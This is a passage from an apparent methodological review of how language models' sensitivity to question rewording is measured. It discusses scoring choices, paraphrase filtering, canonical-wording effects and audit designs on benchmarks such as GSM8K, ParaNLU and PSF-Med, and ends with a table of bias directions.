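| Llama-3 8B, MATH-500 | 11% | 45% |

Llama-3 8B answered only 27% of the MATH-500 wordings correctly, so when its answer changed between wordings, it usually went from one wrong answer to another. Right-or-wrong scoring misses these changes, which makes weak models look more consistent than they are and narrows their gap with stronger ones. On MATH-500, Llama's answers were inconsistent about four times as often as GPT-4.1's under right-or-wrong scoring, and nine times as often when the answers themselves were compared.

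Measures that start from correct canonical answers, such as CIR, also leave out wrong answers that become right when the question is reworded. On GSM8K, taking the majority answer across paraphrases turned about 17 of GPT-4.1's right answers wrong and about 13 of its wrong answers right. A measure of lost correct answers would count only the 17, although wording affected all of the roughly 30. Such a measure is reasonable for testing whether a model keeps the knowledge it has shown, but it doesn't estimate how often the model's answers change.

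### Valid rewordings that filters remove

Strict filters can make a model look more consistent than it is by discarding valid paraphrases that differ greatly from the original. The best evidence comes from Srikanth and colleagues' ParaNLU dataset, in which models judge which explanation of a story is more plausible, or whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely.

Crowdworkers saw each problem in full and reworded part of it. To encourage variety, the screen showed them how many words their version shared with the original as they typed. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase and kept 7,782, covering 1,000 problems. GPT-3 and a specialised paraphrasing model produced another 7,295 that passed the same manual check.

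RoBERTa was less consistent on the human paraphrases than on the machine ones in three of the four datasets. The exception was a set of problems about social norms, which have less context for a paraphraser to use. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure, so a test with only machine paraphrases may miss some of the harder rewordings.

Other explanations are possible, though. The people who wrote paraphrases saw the whole problem, while the paraphrasing models saw only the sentence to reword. The validation rule also allowed small additions, such as mentioning a mantelpiece, so some human versions may have changed more than the wording. And RoBERTa is much older than current models, which may handle varied wording better.

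Srikanth and colleagues considered an automatic entailment check, which tests whether each version follows logically from the other, but found it too strict for their purpose. It accepted machine paraphrases only 3% to 4% more often than human ones, so filtering with it would favour the machine versions slightly. The way machines reword sentences probably matters more.

Filtering can have a larger effect when it removes almost all rewordings of one type. The language model that judged paraphrases for PSF-Med rejected 93.3% of those built around negation. In the paper, paraphrases with negation flipped the answer 39.4% of the time, compared with 7% to 10% for the other types. Removing them lowers the average flip rate even if the judge was wrong about their meaning. People would have to read a sample of the rejected paraphrases to find out how much of the drop was justified.

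A similarity threshold has a weaker effect in the same data. Paraphrases that flipped the answer had an average similarity to the original of 0.966, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.969 for those that didn't. Raising the threshold would remove slightly more flips than non-flips, but the two groups overlap almost completely.

Near-copies also make figures too low. Singh and colleagues had eight questions with identical rewordings, and they argue that these dilute the paraphrase measure without biasing it. That is true of their comparison between prompts, but the questions do lower the inconsistency rate itself.

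The mismatch rate that Faghih and colleagues first measured for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K is not a safe lower bound on instability. Invalid paraphrases push such figures up, and adding GPT-5 as a second judge cut this one by more than a third. Faghih and colleagues call their results "conservative lower bounds" because real users word questions in more ways than a filtered test does, but that reasoning covers only the variety of the paraphrases, not their validity.

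### The choice of reference wording

Many measures compare every paraphrase with the canonical wording, so an unusual canonical wording can change the result. In PSF-Med, for instance, MedGemma-4B tends to answer yes to casual questions and no to formal ones. In one published example, it answered yes to "Can you see cardiomegaly?" (an enlarged heart) and no to "Is there evidence of an enlarged cardiac silhouette?"

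Suppose a model answers yes to one casual wording of a question and no to four formal wordings. Some measures of sensitivity change depending on which wording the benchmark treats as canonical, even though the model's five answers don't change.

| Measure | Casual wording is canonical | A formal wording is canonical |
|---|---|---|
| Per-paraphrase flip rate | 100% | 25% |
| Mismatch | Yes | No |
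| At least one flip | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs of wordings that disagree | 40% | 40% |

The any-flip measure gives the same result whichever wording is treated as canonical, because if the answers to any two wordings disagree, at least one of them must differ from the canonical answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the measure asymmetric, but by their own definition it is not.

In the 500-question check described earlier, the any-flip and pairwise rates had a correlation of 0.94. The rates themselves could still differ substantially, because two rates correlate perfectly even if one is always twice the other.

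The choice of questions can also inflate headline figures. PSF-Med's flip rates of 19.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 come from the 500 questions on which the most models had flipped, so they are probably much higher than the rates on all questions would be. ParaNLU deliberately includes many problems on which RoBERTa was unsure or confidently wrong, so Srikanth and colleagues weighted the results to match the original test. On one dataset, the chance that two paraphrases would get different results fell from 25.2% to 9.9% after weighting.

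A low inconsistency rate can also be accurate but misleading. On one ParaNLU dataset, a simple word-counting model had perfect paraphrastic consistency with only 52% accuracy, about what guessing would give. In PSF-Med, MedGemma-27B flipped its answer about half as often as the smaller MedGemma-4B on questions about whether a finding was present (9.4% versus 18.2%). But when a blank image replaced the X-ray, the larger model gave the same answer to 85% of questions, compared with 66% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency may come from relying little on the image.

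### Audits that check only the flips

An auditor can save time by reading only the paraphrases that changed the model's answer. This finds changes that were mistakenly counted as inconsistency, but it never finds cases where the paraphrase changed the question's meaning and the model wrongly kept its old answer.

Under the earlier example's assumptions, 5% of paraphrases are invalid, and the model's answer flips on 60% of the invalid ones and 5% of the valid ones. This gives the following counts for 10,000 paraphrases.

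| | Answer flipped | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Valid paraphrase | 475 | 9,025 |
| Invalid paraphrase | 300 | 200 |

The true flip rate on valid paraphrases is 475 out of 9,500, or 5.0%. An auditor who checks only flips will delete the 300 invalid flips but leave the 200 invalid paraphrases that didn't flip. The measured rate is then 475 out of 9,700, or 4.9%, so the direct effect on the rate is small.

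The 200 unchanged answers matter more. If a rewording changes "per day" to "per week" and the model gives the old answer, it has misread the new question, yet the test counts the answer as consistent. If all 200 were misreadings, the model would have made 675 errors in handling wording, not 475. For a model that flips on only 1% of valid paraphrases, the 200 would be about twice its 95 valid flips, though a model that consistent might also misread fewer of the altered questions.

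Some of the 200 are probably not misreadings, because the original answer may still be correct or the model may have inferred the intended meaning despite clumsy wording.

MathCheck suggests that faults of this kind may be common. Thomas and Thomas checked 40 of the 129 rewordings by hand and found four faults that their automatic rule had missed. If those 40 were a random sample, the estimate for the full set is about 13 such faults, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 31.

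Checking only flips also makes the judges' mistakes one-sided. Suppose the judges are too strict and reject 15% of valid paraphrases. If they read only the flips, they delete 71 valid flips but no valid non-flips, and the rate falls to 4.2%. If they apply the same standard to every paraphrase, they reject 15% of both groups, and the rate stays at 5.0%. Judges who know that an answer changed may also look harder for a fault that would explain it.

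### A blind audit of flips and non-flips

A better audit samples both flips and non-flips and hides the model's answers from the judges. From the 10,000 paraphrases above, an auditor could draw 200 of the 775 flips and 200 of the 9,225 non-flips, then shuffle them together. At least two judges would independently read each pair of questions without knowing which group it came from. They would answer both versions themselves before deciding whether the questions are equivalent, which should help them notice a small change that affects the answer. A third judge could settle disagreements.

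With perfect judges, the expected result is about 77 invalid paraphrases among the sampled flips and four among the non-flips. Because the auditor sampled flips much more heavily, each group has to be scaled back to its original size:

- Valid flips: 775 × 123/200 ≈ 477
- Valid non-flips: 9,225 × 196/200 ≈ 9,041

The estimated flip rate is 477 out of 9,518, or 5.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.5% to 5.5%.

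The number of invalid paraphrases that left the answer unchanged is much less certain. The four found in a sample of 200 suggest about 185 in the full set, but the interval runs from about 50 to 465. An auditor who mainly wants to find these cases should sample more non-flips. The judges' own answers to the reworded questions would then show how often the model was wrong to keep its original answer.

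Even blind judges may wrongly remove some paraphrases that flip answers, because these may be the unusual ones, which judges are more likely to reject. Reporting results at several levels of strictness would show how much this matters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) plans an audit of this kind with three annotators, who lower a pair's score for specific faults, such as asking for a list instead of one example, changing the intended audience or naming a different entity. The plan commits in advance to separate analyses of all retained pairs, pairs scoring at least 4, and pairs scoring 5, so the researchers can't choose the level that gives the most convenient result.

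Even then, someone would have to read the rejected pairs to learn whether a stricter standard had removed faults or just difficult rewordings.

### The direction of each bias

The table treats each figure as an estimate of true brittleness on one typical rewording.

| Source of bias | Usual direction | Figures affected |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses cancel | Too low | Change in average accuracy |
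| Several paraphrases per question | Too high | Any-flip rate, CIR, worst-case rates |
| Invalid paraphrases | Too high | All flip rates, especially for consistent models |
| Ambiguous questions | Too high | All flip rates, especially for consistent models |
| Rewordings or questions selected because answers changed | Too high | Worst-case rates, scores on benchmarks such as Choi's |
| Scoring error | Usually too high | All flip rates, and accuracy changes when the answer format varies |
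| Sampling noise | Too high | Flip rates from one reply per wording |
| Filters that remove distant but valid rewordings | Too low | All flip rates on filtered tests |
| Near-copies and duplicate paraphrases | Too low | All flip rates, 1 − P_C |
| Right-or-wrong scoring | Too low | Mismatch rate, any-flip rate and 1 − P_C, especially for weak models |
| Pairing a paraphrase with itself | Too low | 1 − P_C when there are few paraphrases |
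| Unusual canonical wording | Either | Per-paraphrase flip rate, mismatch rate, CIR |
| Auditing only flips | Too low | Audited flip rates, surviving share |
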